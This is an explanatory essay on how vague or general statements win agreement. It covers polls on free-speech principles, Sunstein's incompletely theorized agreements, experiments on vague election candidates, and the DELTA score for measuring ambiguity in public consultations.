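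The answers about presidents are much harder to explain without partisan feeling. Among Democrats, 78% said a sitting president should not openly criticize judges, but only 26% said so about Obama. Part of the difference may come from the examples. The question about Trump quoted him calling somebody a "so-called judge", whereas Obama had said that a Supreme Court decision would open the floodgates to special interests. Even among Republicans, 53% thought Trump's remark was inappropriate.

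Democrats may also have taken the question about "a sitting president" to be about Trump, who held the office in the summer of 2017, even though it named nobody. If so, the 78% reflects their opinion of his behaviour more than their commitment to a rule for all presidents.

Something similar may have happened in a Morning Consult (2025) poll that September, in which 49% of Republican voters and 27% of Democrats supported consequences for people who say deeply offensive things. Five years earlier, 37% of Republicans and 68% of Democrats had supported them on a similar question. The question names no speaker, so the parties may have switched places because each had different offenders in mind than before.

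Comparing similar acts by different people is more informative than comparing a principle with a case. In Knight Foundation–Ipsos figures collected by WashU, 85% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans supported protests about racial injustice, while 39% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans supported protests against certifying the 2020 election. The acts are not identical, since respondents may have associated either kind of protest with violence. Still, a difference in reasoning ability between the parties would not easily explain why Democrats were more supportive in one case and Republicans in the other.

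### How to tell the explanations apart

Prothro and Grigg asked only whether people agreed or disagreed, so their figures can't distinguish between these explanations. A survey with a few more questions could, because they lead to different predictions.

| Test | Silent exceptions | Consequences not drawn | A different attitude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before mentioning any case, ask whether the principle has exceptions | People name exceptions that cover the cases they later reject | People say it has none | People say it has none, or name only unrelated ones |
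| Show the principle and the case together | People see no conflict and keep both answers | People see a conflict and change one answer | People may see a conflict but still reject the case |
| Keep the act the same and change who does it | Answers change only if the exception covers that person | Answers change little | Answers follow people's feelings about that person |

The order of the questions matters because somebody who has just refused to let a Communist speak can easily invent an exception to justify it. It would be best to ask a random half of the sample about exceptions before the cases, and the other half only about the cases. If mentioning exceptions changes people's answers about the cases, they were probably not relying on settled exceptions to begin with.

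Even good data might not point to a single explanation. A person may dislike Communists and for that reason sincerely believe that free speech should not extend to them, so that she is both hostile and making a sincere exception. The best explanation may also differ from case to case. On the evidence so far, silent exceptions seem to explain the taxpayers' referendum best, because it involves no especially hated group and education made little difference. Failure to draw the consequences of the principle could explain more of the answers about badly informed voters, and hostility could explain more of the answers about Communists.

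### When people agree on the case and not on the reasons

It would be easy to conclude that general statements win more support than particular ones. But lawyers and diplomats often find the opposite.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein described in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) how judges who disagree about the purpose of law can still agree on who should win a case. They may also agree on a narrow reason for the decision. Sunstein recommended that people who are stuck on an abstract question try moving to a more specific one. In one of his examples, people support protecting endangered species for different reasons. Some think that we have duties to nature, some that a species helps to keep its ecosystem stable, and others that it might one day provide a medicine.

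Suppose that all ten members of a committee want to protect a rare plant, four because it might provide a medicine, three for the sake of the ecosystem and three because they feel a duty to nature. "We should protect this plant" gets ten votes, but "We should protect this plant because it might provide a medicine" gets only four. The second statement says more, since it entails the first, and it gets fewer votes, as the proof predicts.

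Agreeing on a decision without agreeing on the reasons also leaves no guidance for the next case. If the next plant has no medical use and its ecosystem would manage without it, only the three members who believe in duties to nature have a reason to protect it. Critics of this way of deciding cases worry that a series of such decisions may not form a consistent policy. Sunstein replied that judges often have little time and deep disagreements, and that they can show respect for one another by not attacking fundamental beliefs when they don't need to.

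Sunstein also recognized the pattern that Prothro and Grigg had found. He used the term "incompletely specified agreements" for cases where people agree on a principle but disagree about what it requires. For example, people who all support racial equality may disagree about affirmative action.

The French philosopher Jacques Maritain described how people can agree on rights without sharing reasons for them. In 1947, while a United Nations commission was drafting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, UNESCO asked thinkers from many traditions about the philosophical basis of such rights. In his introduction to their collected replies, Maritain recalled a meeting at which someone was astonished that supporters of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. They answered that they did agree, but "on condition that no one asks us why."

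Maritain thought the most anyone could hope for was agreement on rights without agreement on the reasons for them. He thought a Catholic and an atheist would never agree on why torture is wrong, but they could both promise not to practise it. The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in December 1948 with 48 votes in favour, none against and eight abstentions. A declaration that also derived the rights from God, or from the laws of history, would surely have lost many of those votes.

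The rights in the Declaration are more specific than a whole philosophy, but they are still general. "Everyone has the right to freedom of opinion and expression" is at least as general as anything Prothro and Grigg asked about. The Declaration also allows laws to limit these rights for the sake of morality, public order and the general welfare, terms that governments can interpret very differently. Maritain expected disputes to begin when people had to decide which right should give way to another. So the same list of rights can avoid dividing its supporters by giving no reasons for the rights and by not settling the cases they would disagree about.

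### General words do not always mean less content

Sunstein's example and Prothro and Grigg's results are consistent if we compare statements by what they rule out, but they seem to conflict if we rank statements by how general their words are. The particular statement won more support on the committee, while the general one won more support in Ann Arbor and Tallahassee. The committee's general statement rules out everything the particular one does, and more, so the more popular statement there is the one that rules out less.

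In the two cities, a voter who made an exception for taxpayers' referendums understood the principle in a way that no longer entailed the conclusion about non-taxpayers. The conclusion didn't entail her version either, because her version could still exclude many other arrangements, such as allowing only men to vote, or only members of one party. The proof therefore doesn't show which statement should have more supporters. Nearly everyone could agree with the principle because it mostly excluded arrangements that hardly anybody wanted, whereas at least three-quarters of the voters wanted the one arrangement that the conclusion excluded.

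If we could assume a silent exception whenever a principle turned out to be more popular than its consequences, no survey result could count against this explanation. Popper objected to psychoanalysis for the same reason. The explanation therefore needs support from what people say about exceptions before they hear the case. If voters say that the principle has none and then keep non-taxpayers out of the referendum anyway, they are being inconsistent, and the proof doesn't apply to them.

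## Vague proposals and candidates

A resident who agrees that the right speed limit is 20 or 30 is only stating a belief. If she votes for a proposal to set the limit at 20 or 30, she also lets somebody else, such as the council's road engineer, choose between the two, and that person may choose a limit she strongly dislikes.

### Cautious and hopeful residents

Suppose the live sets now list the limits each resident would tolerate, instead of the ones she thinks may be right. Three residents would tolerate only 20, two would tolerate 20 or 30, two only 30, and so on as before. Five of the ten would tolerate 20, so a proposal for exactly 20 gets five votes. When a proposal leaves the choice open, residents might follow either of two rules:

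- *Cautious* residents vote for a proposal only if they would tolerate every limit it permits.
- *Hopeful* residents vote for a proposal if they would tolerate at least one limit it permits.

The table compares these votes with the earlier count of residents who accept each statement as a claim.

| Limits permitted | Accept it as a claim | Vote for it if all are cautious | Vote for it if all are hopeful |
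| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 or 30 | 7 | 2 | 8 |
| 20, 30 or 40 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10, 20, 30 or 40 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Widening the proposal from "20" to "20 or 30" cuts cautious support from 5 to 2. The three residents who would tolerate only 20 drop out, because the engineer might choose 30. It raises hopeful support from 5 to 8, because three residents who would tolerate 30 but not 20 join in.

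The same thing happens in any group, and the two rules are enough to prove it. Let T be the set of limits a resident would tolerate. Let A be the set of limits that a narrow proposal permits and B the set that a wider one permits, so A ⊆ B.

1. If she is cautious and votes for the wide proposal, then B ⊆ T. So A ⊆ T, and she would vote for the narrow proposal too.
2. If she is hopeful and votes for the narrow proposal, then some limit in A is also in T. That limit is in B as well, so she would vote for the wide proposal too.

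Widening a proposal never wins over a cautious voter, though it never loses a hopeful one either. A resident accepts a claim only if it allows every option in her live set, whereas a cautious voter supports a proposal only if every option it allows is in her live set. This is why "20 or 30" can be widely accepted as a claim but have no chance as a proposal in the same village.

Most groups probably contain both kinds of people. Two residents would tolerate both 20 and 30, two would tolerate neither, and the other six would tolerate exactly one. Support for "20 or 30" is therefore two plus the number of hopeful residents among those six. It beats the five votes for "20" only if at least four of the six are hopeful.

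As with the sentence about keeping children safe, much depends on who will decide. A resident has reason to be hopeful if they trust the road engineer and should be cautious if they don't. If everybody knows that the engineer wants 20, then "20 or 30" is in effect a proposal for 20, and both kinds of resident should treat it as one.

### Voting for a lottery

Candidates often leave voters in the same position by promising a change without saying how large it will be. The American political scientist Kenneth Shepsle (1972), in *The Strategy of Ambiguity*, treated such a candidate as a lottery over policies. Tomz and Van Houweling (2009), in *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity*, restate the model. A voter gets utility u(a) from policy a, and she knows the probability f(a) that the vague candidate would carry it out. If the precise candidate promises policy p, she compares

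EU(precise) = u(p)

EU(vague) = the sum of f(a) × u(a) over every policy a that the vague candidate might choose.

Suppose the limit outside the school is now 30. One candidate for the council promises to keep it. Her rival promises to change it but doesn't say which way, and voters think 20 and 40 equally likely. A voter who wants 20 is one step (10 mph) from what she wants if the limit stays at 30. If it changes, she will be either zero steps away or two. Her choice depends on how quickly her dissatisfaction grows with the distance d:

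| Attitude to risk | Dissatisfaction | If the limit stays at 30 | If it changes to 20 or 40 (average) | Votes for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk-averse | d² | 1 | 2 | the precise candidate |
| Risk-neutral | d | 1 | 1 | either |
| Risk-acceptant | √d | 1 | 0.71 | the vague candidate |

A risk-averse voter minds a two-step miss more than twice as much as a one-step miss, so she would rather have 30 for certain. A risk-acceptant voter minds a two-step miss only a little more than a one-step miss, so she gambles on the vague candidate. Voters who want 40 face the same choice in reverse. If enough voters on both sides are risk-acceptant, the vague candidate can beat an opponent exactly between them. The vague candidate can't win over voters who want 30, though, because the precise candidate already offers them their ideal limit.

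The theory needs many voters to be risk-acceptant. Page (1976), in *The Theory of Political Ambiguity*, objected that they may not be, that the theory's predictions are weak, and that it explains only some kinds of vagueness at best. Callander and Wilson (2008), in *Context-Dependent Voting and Political Ambiguity*, cite three studies as evidence that voters are somewhat risk-averse on average. One of these is by Berinsky and Lewis. But Tomz and Van Houweling cite the same study as rejecting risk aversion and finding that most American voters are risk-neutral.

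### Expecting a vague candidate to agree with you

In Shepsle's model, all voters know the odds and agree on them. But a voter who wants 20 may suspect that the candidate who promises a change wants 20 too. This is projection, and it can lead even risk-averse people to support a vague candidate. If the risk-averse voter in the table thinks there is an 80% chance that the candidate means 20, her expected dissatisfaction with a change is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, which is less than the 1 she expects if the limit stays at 30. Any chance above 75% would be enough. A risk-averse voter who wants 40, and is just as confident that the candidate means 40, will also vote for the change, and if the candidate wins, one of the two voters will get the limit she likes least.

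People may project their own views onto all candidates, since psychologists have found that people overestimate how many others share their views. Or they may be optimistic about the positions of candidates they like and pessimistic about the positions of candidates they dislike. In that case, being vague would help a candidate with voters who like her but lose her votes among those who don't.

It is sometimes reasonable for a voter to expect a candidate to agree with her. If she has no other information, her own opinion is some evidence of what others in her community want, including the candidate. A laboratory experiment at the University of Vienna, with 400 participants playing for money, created elections in which this reasoning was correct.

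Before each election, a computer picked one of two urns at random. One contained 7 white balls, 2 black and 6 grey, and the other contained 2 white, 7 black and 6 grey. Each of the 15 voters received a ball from the chosen urn, and the candidates' colours came from the same urn. Nobody knew which urn had been picked. The winning candidate chose a colour as the policy. Voters with a white or black ball earned 15 points if the policy was their own colour, 8 if it was grey and 5 if it was the opposite colour. Candidates could promise one colour, or promise "white or black" and choose after winning.

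A white voter can work out that the mostly white urn has a probability of 7/9. If a candidate who promises "white or black" is herself white or black, the probability that she is white is

(7/9 × 7/9) + (2/9 × 2/9) = 53/81, or about 65%.

A black voter can do the same sum and conclude that the same candidate is probably black.

White and black voters chose this vague candidate over one who promised grey 54% of the time. When everyone knew beforehand that the opponent was grey and would promise grey, the figure rose to 63%. Nearly all the increase came from participants who did well on a separate test of strategic reasoning, whose support rose from 51% to 73%. So people with opposite aims supported the same vague candidate, and those who reasoned more strategically were no less likely to do so.

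However, it is hard to tell whether they did so because each expected the candidate to agree with her. Even if a white voter thought white and black equally likely, the vague candidate would earn her an average of (15 + 5)/2 = 10 points, compared with 8 for grey. Unless she was fairly risk-averse, she therefore had reason to choose the vague candidate without inferring anything from her own colour.

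### An experiment with American voters

Election polls are a poor way to find out whether vagueness wins votes. Candidates tend to be vague where they expect it to do them little harm, and voters learn more about candidates they already like. Tomz and Van Houweling avoided both problems by inventing the candidates. In August 2007, they asked 1,001 American adults how much the government should spend on services, on a seven-point scale from a large increase to a large decrease. Each respondent then compared pairs of candidates, one who took a single position on the scale and one whose statement covered three neighbouring positions. For example, the vague candidate might say that the government should increase services without saying by how much.

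A diagram showed which positions the vague candidate had left open, so the vague statements were underspecified but left little room for different readings. Half the respondents saw candidates with letters for names, and the other half saw a Democrat and a Republican.

Respondents' choices depended much more on how close a candidate's position was to their own than on whether it was vague. Without party labels, they chose the vague candidate 4% of the time when the precise one was at least four steps closer, and 94% of the time when the vague one was at least four steps closer. The vague candidate's distance was measured from the middle of the vague range. Ties, where both candidates were equally close on this measure, isolate the effect of vagueness.

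| Type of tie | Chose the vague candidate, no party labels | Chose the vague candidate, party labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precise candidate at the midpoint of the vague range | 32% | 50% |
| Respondent halfway between the two candidates | 64% | 62% |
| Average of the two | 48% | 56% |

On average, vagueness seems to make little difference without party labels and to help slightly with them. But the 48% average without labels combines a clear defeat for the vague candidate with a clear victory, and Shepsle's model can't easily explain both. For example, a respondent might be two steps from the precise candidate and two from the middle of the vague candidate's range, so that the vague candidate may turn out to be one, two or three steps away. The risk is the same whether the candidates are on the same side of her or on opposite sides, so her attitude to risk should lead her to the same choice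 in both cases.

Tomz and Van Houweling suggest that when two unlabelled candidates have the same midpoint, they differ only in how vague they are. Respondents may then have taken the description as a criticism, or treated vagueness as a character flaw. This seems plausible, and would mean the 32% measures how people react when they are focusing on the vagueness itself. A drafter who offers "about 30" against a rival's "30" would probably get the same reaction.

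Some respondents chose the vague candidate even when the precise candidate held exactly their own position, a choice that neither a taste for risk nor optimism could explain. Without party labels, 25% chose her, and with them 40% did. Other research by the same political scientists put the rate of simple mistakes at about 15%, too low to explain all of these choices, so they think some voters may value flexibility in a politician.

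They also compared each respondent's own choices. After judging a pair that included a vague candidate, respondents judged a matching pair in which a precise candidate at the midpoint replaced the vague one. Those who chose the vague candidate but rejected the precise one were attracted by vagueness, and those who did the reverse were repelled by it.

| | No party labels | Party labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
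| Attracted, out of those who rejected the precise version | 39 of 207 | 16 of 211 |
| Repelled, out of those who chose the precise version | 35 of 275 | 7 of 218 |
| Net gain from being vague | 0.8 percentage points | 2.1 percentage points |

The 95% confidence intervals run from −2 to 4 points without labels and from 0 to 4 with them, so either true effect could be zero. The comparison without labels also leaves out ties in which the precise candidate stood at the midpoint, because replacing the vague candidate would have produced two identical candidates. Vagueness did worst in those ties, so the estimate of 0.8 points may overstate the benefit of vagueness.

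The average was small, but voters differed. Without party labels, people who said they preferred to avoid risks were about 9 percentage points less likely to choose the vague candidate, as Shepsle's model predicts. People who were extremely sure of their own position were also about 9 points less likely to choose that candidate, though this estimate is less certain. With party labels, both effects shrank to about 5 points, which could be due to chance.

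Party labels also led respondents to project their own views onto vague candidates from their own party. When asked to guess where a vague candidate really stood, respondents placed candidates from their own party 0.32 scale steps closer to themselves than the midpoint. They placed candidates from the other party 0.11 steps further away, but that difference could be due to chance. Without labels, they showed no clear bias. This counts against the idea that people project their views onto everyone. It partly supports the idea that projection depends on how people feel about a candidate, since the bias was clear only for candidates from the respondent's own party.

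The votes followed the same pattern. Being vague gained a candidate 5.3 percentage points among members of her own party and caused no net loss among members of the other. But the gain comes from very few people, since vagueness attracted seven of 114 respondents and repelled one.

Statements this vague are common in American campaigns. Tomz and Van Houweling examined 429 statements about tax policy from the debates before the 2008 presidential election. Nearly half covered a single position on a seven-point scale, and 41% covered three.

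### A known range and an unexplained silence

In those experiments, respondents always knew the range of positions the vague candidate might take. Economists say a choice is made under *risk* when the odds are known and under *uncertainty* when they are not. *Vote Choice Under Certainty, Risk, and Uncertainty* (Tiemann 2025) tested both with 1,593 German voters, using unnamed parties on an 11-point left-right scale.

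In the tests of risk, the vague party again covered three neighbouring points on a diagram. It got 49.5% of the choices when the computer placed the parties at random, and about half in both kinds of tie:

| Type of tie | Chose the vague option, United States, no party labels | Chose the vague option, Germany |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precise option at the midpoint of the vague range | 32% | 51% |
| Respondent halfway between the two options | 64% | 50% |

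Tiemann concludes that voters are indifferent to risk and presents this as a replication of the American result. The averages match, but the German respondents neither punished vagueness in one kind of tie nor rewarded it in the other, so the replication doesn't extend to the most surprising part of the American data.

The even split may also have arisen because some respondents looked only at the middle of the bar and ignored its length. In 148 cases, the precise party and the middle of the vague range were both exactly at the respondent's own position. The vague party could therefore be no better than the precise one, yet 49% chose it. Tiemann suggests that these people made a mistake or used some rule unrelated to distance. If they ignored the bar's length, their answers are weak evidence of how they feel about risk.

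For the tests of uncertainty, Tiemann replaced the diagrams with short written descriptions. One party always had a clear position, at either 4 or 8 on the scale. About 400 people read each description of the rival on the opposite side:

| Description of the rival party | Chose the rival |
| --- | --- |
| Its proposals put it at one of three neighbouring points | 40% |
| Its leaders avoided taking positions during the campaign | 25% |
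| Two camps inside it had made a truce, and either might prevail | just under 30% |

The 40% looks like a mild penalty for vagueness, perhaps because the description drew attention to it. The clear party in these groups was on the left or the right at random, so people who didn't care about clarity should have split about evenly. Tiemann treats the 40% as another sign of indifference, because a further group split about 60 to 40 between two precise parties, but that group was choosing between left and right.

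Parties that were silent or divided faced a much larger penalty. Tiemann estimates that such a party would need to be about two scale points better on policy to match a precise rival. Respondents gave policy distance about as much weight as before, so they seem to have disliked these parties for being evasive or divided, not just for being hard to place. The experiment can't fully separate these reasons, because every description that made a party's position uncertain also explained why it was uncertain.

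Residents of the village would be about as unsure of the outcome after hearing "somewhere from 20 to 40, once the engineer has measured the traffic" as after hearing "I'd rather not discuss the limit." Based on the German evidence, a candidate would do much better by giving the range than by declining to discuss the limit.

### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

If projection depends on goodwill, some candidates will gain more from vagueness than others. *Clear as Black and White* (Piston, Krupnikov and colleagues, 2018) tested this with a national sample of American voters who were not Black, varying the race of male candidates. Vague statements increased support for white candidates, because many voters assumed that these candidates shared their positions. They did not increase support for Black candidates, and racially prejudiced voters punished Black candidates for making them. So advice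 to stay vague that is based on the experience of white politicians may be bad for others.

Kevins and Lee (2022), in *Projection in the Face of Centrism*, asked about 5,000 people in Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States to guess the party of an invented politician called John. The description called him a "complete centrist" and gave no party. Voters from across the political spectrum tended to assume that he belonged to their own party. In all three countries they did this more when he shared their social class, but sharing his race made a difference only in the United States. Respondents guessed a party rather than deciding how to vote, but the result suggests that voters can project their own party onto a candidate without a party label if they have some other reason to see the candidate as one of them.

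Tomz and Van Houweling, by contrast, found that respondents didn't project onto candidates without labels. But those candidates were only letters on a scale, while John had parents, a school and a career plan. People may need a person to project onto, which would make projection weaker for the text of a proposal unless readers know and like whoever wrote it.

Real politicians and their rivals have histories, unlike invented candidates. During the 2020 Democratic presidential primary campaign, commentators thought Kamala Harris had been unclear about whether private health insurance should continue. Simas (2021), in *Medicare for All, Some, or None?*, used a survey experiment to test whether this helped her. Ambiguity gave Harris little or no advantage over two of her leading Democratic opponents, and among some respondents it harmed her compared with Elizabeth Warren. It also lowered respondents'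 ratings of her relative to Donald Trump.

In *How Ambiguity on Healthcare May Have Cost Kamala Harris in the 2020 Democratic Primary*, a summary of the research, Simas suggests that Harris's ambiguity may have made Warren more popular among risk-accepting voters who wanted government-run insurance. In Shepsle's model, risk-accepting voters are the ones who like a gamble, but the model doesn't predict that these voters would gamble on Harris, because Warren already offered the government plan they wanted. It also doesn't explain why the effect appeared among risk-accepting voters in particular.

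### How much the issue matters

Voters may forgive their party's candidate for being vague on most issues, but not on the issue they care about most. *Too Important to Ignore* (2022), a conference paper, tests this idea with 1,869 Dutch adults and six issues, including refugees, the minimum wage and a referendum on EU membership.

To measure how much people cared about each policy, the survey gave respondents a budget of credits to spend on votes for or against it. One vote on an issue cost 1 credit, but five votes cost 25, so nobody could claim to care intensely about everything. Respondents then chose between invented candidates from real Dutch parties. On each issue, a candidate agreed with the respondent, disagreed, or made a vague statement.

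On issues that respondents cared little about, a vague candidate did almost as well as one who agreed with them. The more important an issue was to them, the further the vague candidate fell behind. They also saw her as further from their own views, which suggests that they projected those views onto her less. By the paper's estimate, this accounted for about a quarter of the penalty. The rest may be dislike of evasion, but the survey question meant to test that directly failed because respondents didn't understand it.

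A candidate can't agree with everybody, so falling behind a candidate who agrees is not a decisive objection to being vague. The practical alternative is to take the majority's side and disagree with the minority. Let g, v and d be the chances that a voter chooses a candidate who agrees with her, is vague or disagrees with her, and let a be the majority's share of the voters. Vagueness wins more votes if

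v > a × g + (1 − a) × d,

which, as long as voters prefer agreement to disagreement, is the same as

a < (v − d) / (g − d).

For the least important issues, the threshold on the right was about 80%, so candidates did better by being vague unless at least four-fifths of voters were on one side. For the most important issues, it fell to about 55%. Being vague lost only a fifth as many votes as disagreeing with voters on an unimportant issue, but nearly half as many on an important one. A candidate therefore benefits from being vague about an important issue only when the electorate is almost evenly divided.

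*Too Important to Ignore* applies this calculation to Dutch opinion as the survey measured it. A party trying to appeal to the whole country would have done best to be vague about refugees, factory farming and the EU referendum, and to take a clear side on the minimum wage, climate change and whether schools may denounce being gay.

These experiments mostly compare a vague statement with a precise one on a single occasion, before an opponent or a journalist has asked what the vague one means. Their results may therefore overstate the benefits of vagueness. Still, they suggest that vagueness helps a candidate most when her audience already likes her, is divided on the issue and doesn't care much about it, and when she gives a range instead of avoiding the subject.

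The Dutch Social Democrats come close to this case. Among voters who thought well of the party, it did best by being vague about admitting more refugees, second best by supporting the idea, and worst by opposing it. But if the supporters came to care more about the issue, the party would do better to side with them openly, even if nobody changed their mind.

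## Does measured ambiguity raise agreement in public deliberation?

In public consultations, large numbers of people vote on short statements that other members of the public wrote. If vague wording helps opposed groups agree, we should see the effect in those votes.

Dong and colleagues did not find that ambiguous policy statements drew wider support, though they had expected ambiguity to help by postponing disagreement. Two other papers give reasons to expect such an effect. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, argue that drafters are more willing to enact a statute that can bear several meanings, because each drafter can keep the meaning she prefers. Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares*, worry that platforms that promote whatever appeals to opposed groups will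 promote generic posts with little substance.

### How the DELTA score works

DELTA is a way of scoring how much people disagree about what a policy permits. It needs a policy, a set of cases and a set of raters:

1. For each case, every rater answers two questions: does the policy permit this, and does the policy prohibit it?
2. Her verdict is 1 if she says that the policy permits the case and doesn't prohibit it, 0 if she says the reverse, and 0.5 if she gives the same answer to both questions.
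3. If x is the mean verdict of all the raters, their disagreement on the case is 4x(1 − x).
4. The policy's DELTA score is its average disagreement over all the cases. It runs from 0 to 1.

Dong and colleagues use two questions because a policy might not address a case. In their example, a school rule bans students from using AI for homework, and a student uses AI to quiz herself. The rule neither prohibits nor clearly permits this.

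Suppose the policy is "Cars should go slowly past the school" and the case is a limit of 30 mph. Five residents say that the policy permits 30, three say that it prohibits it, and two can't tell. Then

x = (5 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 0) / 10 = 0.6

disagreement = 4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.96.

The formula comes from the chance that two verdicts drawn at random conflict. If we treat a verdict of 0.5 as a coin toss, that chance is 2x(1 − x), which is 0.48 here. It can't exceed 0.5, so doubling it gives a scale from 0 to 1.

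The 0.96 splits exactly into two parts. If v is one resident's verdict, then

indecision within raters = the average of 4v(1 − v) = (2 × 1 + 8 × 0) / 10 = 0.2

conflict between raters = 4 × the variance of v = 4 × (0.55 − 0.36) = 0.76.

Most of the disagreement here is between residents who have made up their minds. But a case gets the maximum of 1 whether all ten residents are undecided or five firmly say yes and five firmly say no. So the total alone doesn't distinguish a sentence that puzzles everyone from one that readers confidently interpret in different ways.

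We can also score "The limit should keep children safe", using the residents' earlier answers about which limits fit it:

| Case | Residents who say it fits | Mean verdict | Disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 30 | 5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 40 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.64 |

The average is 0.75. "The limit should be 20 or 30" scores 0, because all ten residents agree about which limits it permits. "The limit should be 10, 20, 30 or 40" also scores 0, although it rules out nothing. DELTA measures how far readings differ, so a statement with very little content can still get the lowest possible score.

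A high score can also mean that a statement doesn't address the cases being judged. Dong and colleagues tested the score on university speech policies, including "The university affirms its commitment to truth." If every rater says that this policy neither permits nor prohibits an angry Facebook post, every verdict is 0.5 and the measured disagreement is 1, even though the raters all agree that the policy doesn't address the post.

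### Simulated raters and human ones

Scoring hundreds of statements this way takes far more answers than volunteers could easily give, so Dong and colleagues used language models. For pairs of statements on a topic, GPT-5 generated cases that would comply with one and violate the other. It also wrote descriptions, a few sentences each, of 30 fictional people with opposing interests. A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then answered as each person. With 60 cases, this produced 3,600 answers for every statement.

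As a check on the simulation, American adults judged 20 speech policies against 20 real campus controversies. Ten Republicans, ten Independents and ten Democrats rated each policy. The rank correlation between the human and simulated scores was 0.48, where 1 would mean that both put the policies in the same order and 0 that the orders were unrelated. This is a moderate match, but much better than the match from averaging dictionary ratings of how concrete each word is, or from asking a model directly how ambiguous a policy was.

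Another test used twenty statements about whether Australia should become a republic, the subject of a 1999 referendum. Ten sounded vague, but people on both sides would apply them the same way. The other ten sounded concrete but depended on terms that the two sides understood differently. Models that rated the wording directly got the order almost backwards, while DELTA ranked the ten vague-sounding statements as the least ambiguous. The test illustrates that a sentence can sound vague without dividing its readers, but it doesn't show how often direct ratings fail, because Dong and colleagues built the set to expose their weakness.

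People may also agree with every sentence in a text but disagree about what the whole text requires. A village charter might say both "Keep children safe" and "Keep traffic moving" without saying which matters more. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in AI "constitutions", which in their research are lists of principles that language models inferred from people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers. They kept each list fixed and compared two ways of using it to choose between answers. A model either read the whole list and picked an answer, or applied each principle separately, with the majority of principles deciding.

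The two methods agreed on 73.4% of the choices on average, compared with 50% expected by chance. When Clifford and colleagues discarded poor principles and rewrote doubtful ones, agreement rose to 78.4%. A study by He and colleagues found that revising ambiguous rules made a panel of AI judges more consistent. Neither experiment measured whether people endorsed the rules, so the results show how much a written text can leave open to interpretation, but not whether ambiguity wins support.

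### Support from both sides

Dong and colleagues took their evidence about support from Polis, an online platform where participants submit short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's. Polis groups participants who tend to vote alike. The researchers used a 2015 consultation on how Taiwan should regulate Uber and similar services, and three that accompanied Austria's citizens' assembly on climate policy in 2022. Each consultation had two main opinion groups.

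They measured a statement's support across the divide by the lower of the two groups' agreement rates, so high agreement in one group can't make up for low agreement in the other. If 90% of one group and 30% of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.3. A statement that 60% of each group agrees with scores 0.6.

If ambiguity helped people from different groups agree, the more ambiguous statements would tend to have higher support on this measure. The table includes only statements that at least 20% of each group responded to.

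| Consultation | Statements compared | Rank correlation between ambiguity and support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ride-hailing, Taiwan | 63 | Close to zero |
| Production and consumption, Austria | 126 | Close to zero |
| Housing, Austria | 91 | No clear relationship |
| Energy, Austria | 133 | Negative |

Dong and colleagues repeated the analysis with other cutoffs for the minimum response rate. For ride-hailing and consumption, the correlations stayed between −0.30 and +0.16, and the 95% confidence intervals always included zero. For energy, the correlation was negative at every cutoff, and at cutoffs from 10% to 40% it lay between −0.14 and −0.30, with intervals that excluded zero. Dong and colleagues treat the energy result as only suggestive, because it appeared in one of the four consultations and the ordinary linear correlation was weaker. No consultation showed a stable positive correlation.

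The agreement rates leave out people who passed. If 40 people agree with a statement, 10 disagree and 50 pass, its agreement rate is about 80%, although only 40% of those who saw it agreed. People may well pass on statements they can't make sense of. If they do, the measure overstates support more for ambiguous statements than for clear ones, and counting everyone who saw each statement could make the relationship between ambiguity and agreement less positive or more negative.

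### Weaker agreement in divided groups

To measure how strongly people agree, which Polis votes don't record, Dong and colleagues used an earlier British experiment with the Habermas Machine, an AI system that writes statements meant to express a group's common ground. Groups of four or five people gave their opinions on questions such as whether to raise the minimum wage. The system drafted four statements, the group ranked and criticized them, and the system drafted four more. Participants rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7.

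Dong and colleagues scored the groups' top-ranked statements for ambiguity and ordered them by score within each question. They kept only the 203 discussions that had begun with at least one person on each side, which left 1,706 ratings. As ambiguity increased, the share of people who strongly agreed fell significantly. The shares who slightly agreed and who were neutral both rose, together by about as much as strong agreement fell, and the share who disagreed changed little.

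A simple count of supporters would miss part of this because it doesn't distinguish slight from strong agreement. It would show only the shift towards neutral, which is a loss of support.

Dong and colleagues conclude that ambiguity made existing supporters less enthusiastic and did not win over opponents. Disagreement stayed steady, which fits this conclusion. But the analysis pools the ratings of everyone in a divided group, so it doesn't show directly whose agreement weakened. Some people who strongly agreed with the clearer statements may have been opponents at first, until a clear compromise won them over.

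### How far to trust the result

The most obvious weakness is the simulated raters, which Dong and colleagues compared with people only on American campus speech, not on any of the consultations. For a British question about prison numbers, one simulated rater was an American, a 67-year-old homeowner in Michigan. Translation may also have affected the scores for the Polis consultations, since it can easily add or remove ambiguity. Participants had voted on statements in Chinese or German, but the scores were based on machine translations into English.

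Inaccurate scores make a real relationship look weaker. If the errors are unrelated to support, and the simulation is as accurate for climate policy as for campus speech, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as roughly 0.3 × 0.48 = 0.14. Among 126 statements, chance can easily produce a correlation of that size. So a modest benefit could have gone undetected in any one consultation, although a large benefit would probably have shown up in at least one of the four.

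The instructions to the raters may matter more. Dong and colleagues told human raters to apply each policy like a referee and ignore their own opinions of it, but told the model to answer from the simulated person's point of view. Hatred of Uber may lead a simulated taxi driver to judge a case differently from a simulated passenger, even if both understand the statement the same way. The score would then partly measure how controversial a statement is. Controversial statements tend to lose the support of one side, so this could hide a benefit of ambiguity.

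Nobody assigned the wording at random either. People may write ambiguously because a problem has no popular solution or because they are careless. Dong and colleagues also did not adjust for a statement's length or for extreme rhetoric. A stronger test would be to show voters, at random, either a clear or an ambiguous version of the same proposal.

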